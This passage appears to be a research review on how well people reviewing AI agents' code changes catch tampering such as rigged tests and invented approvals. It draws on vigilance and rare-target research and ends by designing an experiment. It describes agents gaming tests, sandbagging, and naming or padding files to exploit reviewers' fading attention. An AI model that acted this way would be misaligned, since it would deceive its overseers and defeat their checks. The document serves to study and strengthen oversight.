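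The usual explanation is that watching is hard and gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) calls this the predominant account and describes a rival one, in which people's minds wander. A third possibility is that people still notice the signals but want more evidence before reporting one. They may expect too many signals at first and report too often, then cut back as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published experiments that strongly supports this idea. A maintainer who has just been warned about tampering probably also expects too much of it at first.

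Researchers still disagree about how much of the decrement is a loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues found such a loss in most of the 138 experimental conditions they analysed in 1995. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these tasks make almost no false alarms. If their threshold for reporting a target rises, hits fall but false alarms can hardly fall further, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

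To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch for words naming four-legged creatures, and showed some of them a few tempting wrong answers, such as creatures without four legs. When they compared only the responses to targets and tempting words, people's threshold for responding had risen but their sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that sensitivity can appear to fall when it hasn't, but think it goes too far to rule out a real loss in every task. They add that people may stop looking for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms.

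Much of this may not apply to code review. By 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. Mackworth's pointer jumped and moved on, but a rigged test stays on the screen for as long as the maintainer wants to read it.

In one early experiment in Klein and Feltmate's review, people pressed buttons in response to flashes of light while also watching a clock like Mackworth's. Over time they missed more of the clock's signals and responded more slowly to the flashes. Thirty-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced both problems. If reviewing works the same way, tired maintainers will get worse at both judging the task and spotting tampering, and a short break will help more than another reminder to watch for it.

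### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like, so research on this *low-prevalence effect* is a better guide to code review. In an experiment Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

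A leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations stricter, a very large difference, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller experiments tended to find bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

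Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
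|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated during normal work, when the patients seemed real.

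Tampering may be rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches in a game where players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were not the same as the common ones, so some may have been harder to recognise. A tampering rate of one in 1,000, or 0.1%, would fall in that lower range, and if it covers several kinds of tampering, each kind is even rarer.

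Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found the same effect with malicious emails. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so a drop from 2% to 1% lowers accuracy about as much as a drop from 20% to 10%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. A project that installs a scanner for tampering would probably still be safer overall, but its maintainers could catch a smaller share of the tampering that gets past the scanner.

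Feedback can change the direction of the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that they were right to report nothing. Levari and colleagues, cited by Caruso and colleagues, had people sort items into categories without feedback, and when one category became rare, people began to put items in it that they would previously have left out. Maintainers who never see real tampering might similarly start reporting innocent oddities. In visual search, though, withholding feedback has usually weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

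If maintainers report a clean change as tampering, the author will usually soon explain why it is legitimate, but if they approve a tampered one, they may never find out. This uneven feedback should make them report less, though nobody seems to have tested that in code review.

### Growing used to the instruction

People also pay less attention to a warning when they have seen it many times. In a brain-imaging experiment by Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015), activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and fell further with more repetitions. In a later study by the same team, attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people became less likely to heed permission warnings when they installed apps on their phones. Warnings whose appearance changed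 kept people's attention better.

A line above every pull request that reads "check for signs of tampering" would probably lose its effect in much the same way. An instruction that a maintainer hears once and has to remember is less like these warnings and more like radiologists' standing duty to report important incidental findings. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) note that radiologists miss such findings at an undesirably high rate.

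If maintainers stop looking for tampering, their attention should return to the main task. In Scullin and colleagues' experiment with "crossbar", watching for the nonfocal target had stopped interfering with the main task by the time a target appeared, but most of the benefit of watching was gone too.

Some of the drawbacks could outlast the benefit if the organisation builds the instruction into a procedure. A maintainer who must open every changed permission file and tick "no tampering found" will keep spending time on it after they stop expecting to find anything. They might also keep rejecting odd-looking work out of habit. But the effects Hoes and colleagues found on belief in true and false statements had disappeared within a week, so the extra strictness may fade too.

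Experimenters have found that people detect fewer targets over time, pay less attention to warnings over time, and do worse on their main task while watching for targets that never appear, but they measured these effects in separate tasks. It is an inference that the three would combine in someone reviewing AI work, and a weaker inference that the harm to the reviewer's judgment of the task would last longer than any improvement in catching tampering.

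### Less attention for the last files

Reviewers' attention can also run out within one review. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the positions of these two files for about half the participants.

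| | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that left out one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the missing "break" could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Each file had only 44 to 63 lines, so attention seems to decline well before a review becomes long by professional standards. Reviewers don't seem to notice this, since about three-quarters said that a bug's position hadn't affected whether they found it.

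Records from real projects show a much weaker pattern. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests in *Does Order Matter?*. When developers changed a file again soon afterwards, the change involved fixing a bug 56.7% of the time for files listed first and 61.5% of the time for files listed thirtieth. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and files late in the alphabet may differ in other ways, so position may not be the cause.

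Attention was more clearly linked to the size of the pull request. With each additional file, the odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it.

Nobody told the reviewers in either study to watch for tampering. But an agent that chooses its own file names can influence which file comes last, and it can add harmless files to make a change longer. A maintainer who starts with the riskiest files, or returns to the last ones after a break, would be harder to exploit this way. Either habit should also help catch ordinary bugs.

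### Planting test cases

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add fake ones. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other threat into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was fake. The system records the share of fake threats each screener finds. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they go back to screening.

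Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where students searched for a letter T among Ls. One real trial in ten contained a T. Adding 50 test trials that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets that students found, and false alarms stayed at around 1%. With the test trials included, a quarter of all displays contained a T.

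The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that were never planted. In a second experiment, students searched for Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they found more real Ts but no more real Os. In a third experiment, four-fifths of the planted targets were of one kind, and eye tracking showed that planting drew people's eyes towards shapes resembling that kind. A project that plants only rigged tests might therefore help its maintainers find rigged tests but not invented approvals.

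In a fourth experiment, planted targets still helped when students got no feedback on them. Averaged over the groups with and without feedback, students found the more frequently planted target 78.9% of the times it appeared in blocks with planted trials and 70.5% in blocks without them. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common.

If so, planting might also increase false alarms. Becker and colleagues' task left little room for such an increase, because students rarely mistake an L for a T. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In that task, people searched luggage for guns and knives, which are easier to confuse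 with harmless objects than an L is with a T. Reviewers can similarly confuse a strange but innocent permission change with a malicious one. Planting is also not always the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

Fake cases also have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images containing fake threats. The images came from an airport where screeners had found 88% of the fake threats. The raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others were in places a terrorist would not put them. Screeners could learn to spot the fakes and score well without getting better at finding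 real threats. Similarly, a maintainer might learn to spot planted changes if they always come from a new account.

Planting tampered changes could also distort the main judgement of whether a change is faulty. Suppose 100 of a project's 1,000 changes are faulty and one involves tampering. If the head of security plants 50 more changes that are both faulty and tampered with, the share with tampering rises from 0.1% to 4.9%, as intended. But the share of faulty changes also rises, from 10% to 14%, and maintainers may start rejecting real work more readily.

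In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016), people switched between two search tasks while the researchers varied how common targets were in one of them. This affected performance in the other task too, but only when the two tasks used similar-looking items. A maintainer looks for bugs and tampering in the same code, so the two thresholds may be hard to keep apart.

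The head of security could keep the share of faulty changes at 10% by making only 5 of the 50 planted changes faulty, for a total of 105 in 1,050. The other 45 would be correct fixes with, say, an invented approval in the description. But if real tampering usually hides a fault, maintainers would learn from these cases to ignore a useful sign of faulty work. Some of the planted cases should also be clean changes that look odd, so that maintainers can't score well by reporting everything.

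## How review of AI output can divide or combine the two jobs

If maintainers struggle to keep the two thresholds separate, an organisation could have them do the two jobs at different times, give the jobs to different people, or use software to do some of the watching for tampering. Researchers have hardly tested these arrangements on reviewers of AI work, so the choice depends partly on experiments with voters and with people supervising AI assistants.

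### Current instructions

Organisations that test AI systems often look for cheating in *transcripts*, the records of what an agent did and wrote during a test. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of transcripts with human-checked labels for behaviour that could spoil a test result, mainly *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing the task as intended) and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). METR built the collection to test how reliably AI models detect such behaviour, and included harmless transcripts for comparison.

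The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has too many transcripts for people to read, so AI models search them for cheating first. CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" AI reviewers, check by hand what they flagged and then refine their instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes similar instructions in more detail. For each kind of bad behaviour, the AI reviewer gets a definition, a procedure for deciding whether the behaviour is present, and worked examples. It can also mark a transcript as a "tough call". These instructions are far more specific than "watch for tampering", but the reviewer looks only for the bad behaviour and doesn't also have to judge the work.

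The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a wider search, in which a team checked 6,390 transcripts for quality problems, such as faulty tools, and for distinctive ways the models failed. None of these organisations appears to have published a test of whether looking for cheating changes how well a reviewer judges the rest of the work.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to giving one person two jobs. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in education and credit scoring. Providers of these systems must enable human overseers to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on what a machine tells them. Overseers who watch for automation bias are looking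 for a weakness of their own rather than for someone else's intent to tamper, but either kind of watching could make people reject more. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

The AI Act doesn't explain how to make overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think many providers will simply add a notice. They also warn of overcorrection, in which overseers discount the AI's output too heavily. Providers might even encourage this to comply with the Act, although overriding a good output would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about. Either bias would be hard to prove, since one decision rarely reveals it and many of the decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier call for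 more experiments, and want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

### One reviewer with both jobs

The main arrangements differ in what they cost:

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Cost avoided | Cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, both jobs at once | The change and both instructions | A verdict and any report of tampering | A second reading | Divided attention |
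| One reviewer, main task first | The change, then the watch instruction | A verdict, then any report | Suspicion during the main judgement | A second reading, and some revised verdicts |
| One reviewer, watch first | The change and the watch instruction, then the main question | Any report, then a verdict | Relying on a rigged test | A second reading, and suspicion that carries over |
| Two reviewers, one job each | The change and one instruction for each person | A separate verdict and report | Divided attention | Another person's time, and someone to combine the findings |
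| Automated checker and one reviewer | The change, plus an alert if the checker raises one | A verdict and a response to any alert | Constant watching | False alerts, and too much trust when there is no alert |

Doing both jobs at once takes the least effort, and the maintainer can immediately use what they learn from one job in the other. But it risks the loss of speed or accuracy seen in the memory and luggage experiments.

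Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who had both jobs but weren't told to watch for tampering. Each of the 22 participants did eight online tasks alone, such as buying something, and supervised an AI agent on eight others. The agent was Operator, a 2025 OpenAI system that used websites on a person's behalf. Participants watched a recording of it and could stop it if they disagreed with what it was doing. Each website contained one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data, but the researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

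In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the trick more often when supervising. They avoided it equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 tasks, which matches their figures only if the four ties count as improvements. With the pre-ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%, but only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for any one task mean little.

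The agent, rather than its supervisors, may have been responsible for avoiding many of the tricks. When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those five tasks, between 25% and 82% of supervisors avoided the trick, depending on the task, so many apparently let the agent go ahead. Supervisors also protected themselves by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the trick. Every website was manipulative, so the experiment can't show how often supervisors would have stopped an agent that was doing a good job on an honest website.

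People also looked at less when they supervised an agent. They reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." A maintainer who follows an agent's description through the code could miss both bugs and tampering in files the description leaves out.

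### Separating the jobs in time

No experiment seems to have tested which job a reviewer of AI work should do first. If the maintainer gives a verdict on the fix before hearing about tampering, the warning can't affect that verdict. This works only once, because the maintainer will expect a search for tampering the next time. Students in Valdez and Bugg's study slowed down even on trials with nothing to watch for when those trials alternated with ones where they had to watch for something. It may therefore help to judge ten changes on the main task first and then check all ten for tampering.

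The maintainer also has to be free to revise the verdict if they find a rigged test on the second reading. They may also find ordinary bugs, but that might happen on any second reading, so it wouldn't show that looking for tampering had helped.

A maintainer who looks for tampering first knows which tests to trust before judging the fix. Hauser and Schwarz's participants also reasoned better after seeing a trick question. But an odd but innocent permission change could make the maintainer doubt a sound fix. Whichever job comes second may also get less care, just as reviewers found fewer bugs in the last file than in the first.

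Judging the fix first seems better when nearly all changes are free of tampering, because it protects the judgement that matters in nearly every review. Checking for tampering first makes more sense when the verdict depends heavily on something the agent could have altered, such as tests it wrote itself.

### Two reviewers with one job each

Gaube and colleagues allow oversight duties to be divided among different people, provided that someone assigns them explicitly. Cave's advice on luggage screening was similar. Neither source reports an experiment in which one reviewer of AI work judged quality while another looked for tampering.

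Article 14 does require two people in one case. Before anyone acts on an identification by certain biometric systems, at least two competent people must each verify it, although national or EU law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people do the same job, so the rule protects against one person's mistake but doesn't relieve either of them of a second task.

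A second reviewer could look for ordinary bugs instead of tampering. Suppose each of two maintainers catches 70% of ordinary bugs and their misses are unrelated. If both look for bugs, they catch 91% between them, since only 9% get past both. If one looks for tampering instead, they catch about 70%, plus any bugs that person happens to notice along the way. In practice, a second person looking for bugs would add less than this example suggests, because a bug that one person misses is often hard for the other to see too.

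Two reviewers can also hold up more good work. If one wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes, the other wrongly reports 5% of clean ones for tampering, and either can block a change, then 14.5% of sound, clean changes will be blocked (1 − 0.90 × 0.95). The project could reduce this by having a third person decide whether reports of tampering justify a delay.

When the two jobs are divided, both reviewers may also miss some faults. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, a few reviewers said that finding the weak password protection wasn't their responsibility. The maintainer judging the fix might trust an altered test, while the one looking for tampering might see the alteration but not know enough about the fix to recognise it as a trick. They need to compare notes, preferably after the first maintainer has recorded a verdict, so that the other's suspicion doesn't influence it.

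### A checker that alerts a person

With an automated checker, the maintainer can concentrate on the fix until an alert arrives. The amount of protection depends on how people respond to alerts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people often approve what they should probably stop.

In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. Some participants had to approve or refuse every action. Others decided only on the 10 actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven that overreached. The model allowed the other eight automatically.

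| | People decided every action (34 people) | People decided referred actions (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Decisions per person | 18 | 10 |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

This is one of the few experiments on AI agents that score both kinds of error. If blocking an action counts as rejection, the group averages give a d′ of about 1.8 without the checker and 2.0 with it. The threshold, c, rises from about 0.7 to 0.9, which means a slightly stronger tendency to approve. Both differences are small and could be due to chance. The checker saved each person eight decisions, apparently without much effect on the final outcomes.

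The checker caught every overreaching action, but people still approved 46% of them. Seven of its 10 referrals concerned real overreach, whereas a checker for tampering in a project where tampering is rare would mostly raise false alarms. People spent 12 seconds on each decision, compared with 8 seconds when they had to decide on every action, so they weren't simply rushing.

The assistant's wording may explain some of this, since it described each action in the same neutral words in every group. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, the dismissible alerts named the suspected trick and did reduce how often people followed the chatbot. An alert that reads "this test no longer checks the result" might therefore work better than one that only requests the maintainer's approval for a change to a test.

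Overreach also differs from tampering. The assistant openly stated what it was going to do, and some approvals were reasonable. For example, 84% of people with the checker let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. No one was told to watch for overreach, so the experiment can't show whether that instruction would have helped.

Another 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action. Yan added some of these participants later without random assignment, but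 the gap was at least as large among those recruited at the start. People in all the groups felt highly in control. A project's maintainers may feel just as safe if they tell its checker to "ask a maintainer about anything odd", although that instruction only postpones the decision.

### General and specific wording

The best comparison of different ways of prompting people to check a machine's output comes from voting. Some polling places use touch-screen machines that print a paper ballot, and hacked machines could print the wrong choices. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Michigan, where 241 people thought they were trying out a new kind of voting machine. The researchers had altered the machines so that every printed ballot differed from the voter's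 choices in one contest.

| What voters received | People | Examined the ballot | Told a poll worker about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A request before voting to check the ballot carefully | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| A reminder after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| A question after printing: had they reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
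| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The reminder made far more people look at their ballots than the question did, but four people in each group reported the change. People counted as looking if they examined the ballot for at least two seconds, which isn't long enough to check 13 contests. An organisation that measures only whether reviewers opened the right files could wrongly conclude that its instruction was working.

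Bernhard and colleagues recommend prompting voters after the ballot prints, which fits the finding that security messages work better when they don't interrupt another task. But the evidence on timing is limited. Two of 30 people reported the change when the request came before voting, compared with four of 31 when the question came at the scanner.

The list made the biggest difference, and the list with the question was the only combination that reliably increased reports. People with a list could check each line of the ballot against the intended choice. They were also voting for candidates chosen at random, so they may have taken more care than with their own choices. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) concluded in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that voters mostly can check their ballots but mostly don't. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*,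 Kortum (2022) required people to compare ballots with a list, and they made only four errors in 1,440 contests.

The checklists in Braz and colleagues' code review experiment added little, perhaps because they contained questions rather than answers. The closest equivalent to the voters' list would be a record of what the change should do and which files it should modify, written before the agent started. A maintainer comparing the code with that record could notice a missing case or an unexplained permission change without deciding in advance whether to look for mistakes or tampering. The record would help with both jobs, but not with faults it doesn't cover.

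None of the prompts mentioned tampering. Of the 44 voters who reported a discrepancy in the survey afterwards, five thought they might have caused it themselves. A warning about tampering might help such voters interpret the discrepancy. It might also lead voters who had pressed the wrong button to blame the machine. The experiment couldn't measure these false alarms because it included no correctly printed ballots.

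### AI models as overseers

Giving both jobs to an AI model saves people's time, but a model's threshold can shift too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each recommendation either met all of several requirements, such as a low price and good service, or failed one. The reviewing model also saw excerpts from customer reviews, including one that revealed the failure if there was one. Its instructions were always the same: the assistant is sometimes wrong, so verify its claims against the evidence.

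The researchers varied the *procedural trace*, the assistant's account of how it had reached its answer. Some recommendations had no trace, some had a short one and others had a detailed one that went through each requirement. A fourth version added a claim to have double-checked one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the very requirement it failed, so the claim was false, much like an agent's invented approval. These are the results when the excerpts didn't state which restaurant they were about:

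| Trace | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 75% | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | −1.58 |

The false claim didn't fool the models, but longer traces made them reject more correct answers. Sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The models already caught almost every wrong answer without a trace, so traces could hardly improve detection in this experiment. If the faults were better hidden, a detailed trace might help an overseer find them or persuade it to overlook them.

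Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on the base rate. Going from no trace to a detailed one cut missed faults from 1.4% to 0% and raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half the answers are wrong, Chen and colleagues calculate that this pays off only if missing a fault costs about 15 times as much as a false alarm. If only 10% are wrong, the same calculation gives 135 times:

(0.9 × 0.21) ÷ (0.1 × 0.014) = 135

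In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt described. Labelling the excerpts eliminated this reason and cut the odds of rejecting a correct answer by about two-thirds. Even with labels, three of the five models rejected more correct answers as the trace grew longer, often because no excerpt confirmed that a requirement was met. The rejection rates of the other two, both Anthropic models, hardly changed.

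If such a model screens changes before a maintainer sees them, it could reject a lot of sound work, and the maintainer may not be able to tell from its confidence which rejections to doubt. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the model with the most false alarms, was 94.4% confident on average when it wrongly rejected an answer and 94.9% confident when it rightly accepted one. The confidence of Google's Gemma 3 was a more useful guide, averaging 76% for wrong rejections and 91% for correct acceptances.

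Chen and colleagues suggest having one model verify the trace and another judge the answer. They haven't tested this, and they didn't vary the instruction to be wary or run the same tasks with people. The nearest equivalent for a maintainer would be to judge the code before reading the agent's account of how carefully it checked its work.

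## An experiment that would measure the effect directly

Braz and colleagues varied what they told reviewers to look for, but the code had no ordinary bugs for reviewers to miss. Yan scored both kinds of error but told nobody to watch for overreach. A company with enough maintainers could vary the instructions and score both kinds of error in one experiment on its own code reviews.

### Four groups

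The experimenters tell the maintainers that the study is about code review and assign them at random to four groups. Everyone reviews changes from an AI agent in a copy of the project where nothing can reach real users. They all answer the same question, "Does this change fix the bug?", and the groups differ only in the message they read first.

| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| No instruction | None |
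| Neutral | "Please read every file before you decide, including the description and the tests." |
| Watch | "Some changes may try to mislead you or hide something. Please report anything like that." |
| Watch with reminder | The watch message, plus "Your main job is still to decide whether the fix works." |

Comparing the watch group with the group that got no message shows what would happen if the company sent the warning. But almost any request might make people more careful, so the neutral group is needed to show what the mention of tampering adds. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) provides a similar example from lie detection, using data simulated from a real experiment in which people received emotion training, bogus training or none. In these data, the probability that training made people better at telling lies from truths was about 99% for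 both the real and the bogus training. Without the bogus group, the improvement would have looked like proof that the training's content worked.

The reminder makes one message longer than the others. The experimenters can add a harmless sentence, such as one on how to save a draft, to the neutral and watch messages so that all three are equally long.

Recruiting people for "a study of tampering" would warn the group that is supposed to get no warning. Similarly, *The design of phishing studies* notes that results from people who know they are looking for phishing may not represent ordinary users, who rarely get reminders to look for it.

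Maintainers may also tell each other about the messages, which would make the groups more alike. The company could avoid this by giving everyone in a team the same message, but Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, note that allowing for some sharing often takes fewer extra participants than assigning whole groups. If one in ten people in the no-instruction group hears the warning and acts on it, an effect of 5 percentage points shrinks to 4.5, and the experiment needs roughly a quarter more judgements.

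### The changes they review

Each maintainer reviews 24 changes:

| | Clean | Tampered |
|---|---|---|
| **The fix works** | 10 | 2 |
| **The fix does not work** | 10 | 2 |

The experimenters prepare all four versions of every change and show each maintainer only one, chosen at random. That way, no group gets easier code than another, and only the tampering can make the tampered changes harder to judge than the clean ones. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) describes a code review experiment that also randomly paired code with invented authors. That experiment disclosed AI use only in a line of the commit message, and an invented approval could appear just as inconspicuously.

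The tampering must not reveal whether the fix works. If every altered test hides a bug, a maintainer who notices the alteration can conclude that the fix doesn't work without reading it. Telling maintainers to watch for tampering would then seem to make them better judges of code. An invented approval or an unrelated change to file permissions avoids this problem because either can accompany a good fix or a bad one. It also helps to ask whether the change fixes the bug rather than whether it is fit to merge, since tampering alone could make it unfit.

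Half the fixes in this experiment are faulty, which is probably more than in real work. The company can estimate accuracy for its own mixture with a model of lie detection that the communication researcher Timothy Levine describes in *Deception and Deception Detection*. Applied to code, it gives:

accuracy = (share of sound fixes × accuracy on sound fixes) + (share of faulty fixes × accuracy on faulty fixes)

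The result will be approximate, because people also become less inclined to report a fault when faults are rare. A second experiment with 10% faulty fixes would show how much this matters, but each maintainer would then see only two faulty fixes among 20 clean changes.

The experiment can't use a realistic rate of tampering. At one change in 1,000, a group of 107 maintainers reviewing 24 changes each would see only two or three tampered changes between them. The experimenters can instead put four tampered changes among each maintainer's last eight. The first 16 would then contain no tampering, as in most weeks of real work, so the experimenters could use them to measure any harm that watching for tampering does to reviewers' judgment when there is none to find.

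### What to record

For every change, the experimenters record the verdict, the maintainer's estimate of how likely the fix is to work (from 0% to 100%), any comments and the time spent on each file. Verdicts on the clean changes give d′ and c for the main task. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

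The experimenters can also use the estimates to check how well calibrated each group is and to calculate the area under the curve. Comparing average estimates instead of areas could mislead them. In one experiment on the *Bad News* game, average ratings suggested that players had become better at telling true news from fake, but Higham and colleagues found that the area had hardly changed.

Comments show whether a maintainer who rejected a faulty fix found the bug or only felt uneasy. The experimenters should place about half the bugs near the tests and permissions, where someone watching for tampering is likely to look, and the rest in places such as date calculations. If they recorded only reports of tampering, they would probably find that warned maintainers report more of it, but they wouldn't learn whether those maintainers caught the other bugs.

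Asking "did you see any tampering?" after each change would spoil the comparison, because every group would be watching for tampering from the second change onwards. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes an experiment in which making people sad lowered their satisfaction with life, unless the researchers first asked them how they felt. The code review experiment with invented authors may have had the opposite problem. Participants had to state the author's level before they rated the code, which could have strengthened the measured effect of seniority.

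All the groups should get the same comment box, labelled "Anything else the team should know?", and someone who doesn't know which group a maintainer was in should count the comments that mention tampering. After the last verdict, the maintainers go back through the changes and mark any they think someone tampered with, which gives each group a d′ and c for tampering. This second look will probably turn up things they missed the first time, so the comments are a better guide to what they would report at work. Any questionnaire about suspicion should also wait until the end, and the experimenters should leave out trick questions that test attention, since these can make people think harder about whatever follows.

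### How many maintainers it takes

Suppose maintainers without an instruction are right about 80% of clean changes, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 75%. Julious and Campbell (2012), in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, give a formula for the number of judgements needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. For the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, z₂ is 0.84. The result is:

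n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,091

This assumes that every judgement is independent, as if 1,091 people had each reviewed one change. In fact, some maintainers are better than others, so 20 judgements from one person tell the company less than 20 from different people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

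In this formula, m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, the correction works for right-or-wrong outcomes as long as m is the same for everyone. If each maintainer judges 20 clean changes and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,130 judgements, or 107 maintainers, so the four groups need 428 maintainers in total.

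Nobody will know the correlation in advance. Most fall between 0 and 0.20 in practice, and the number of maintainers per group depends heavily on it:

| Clean changes per person | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
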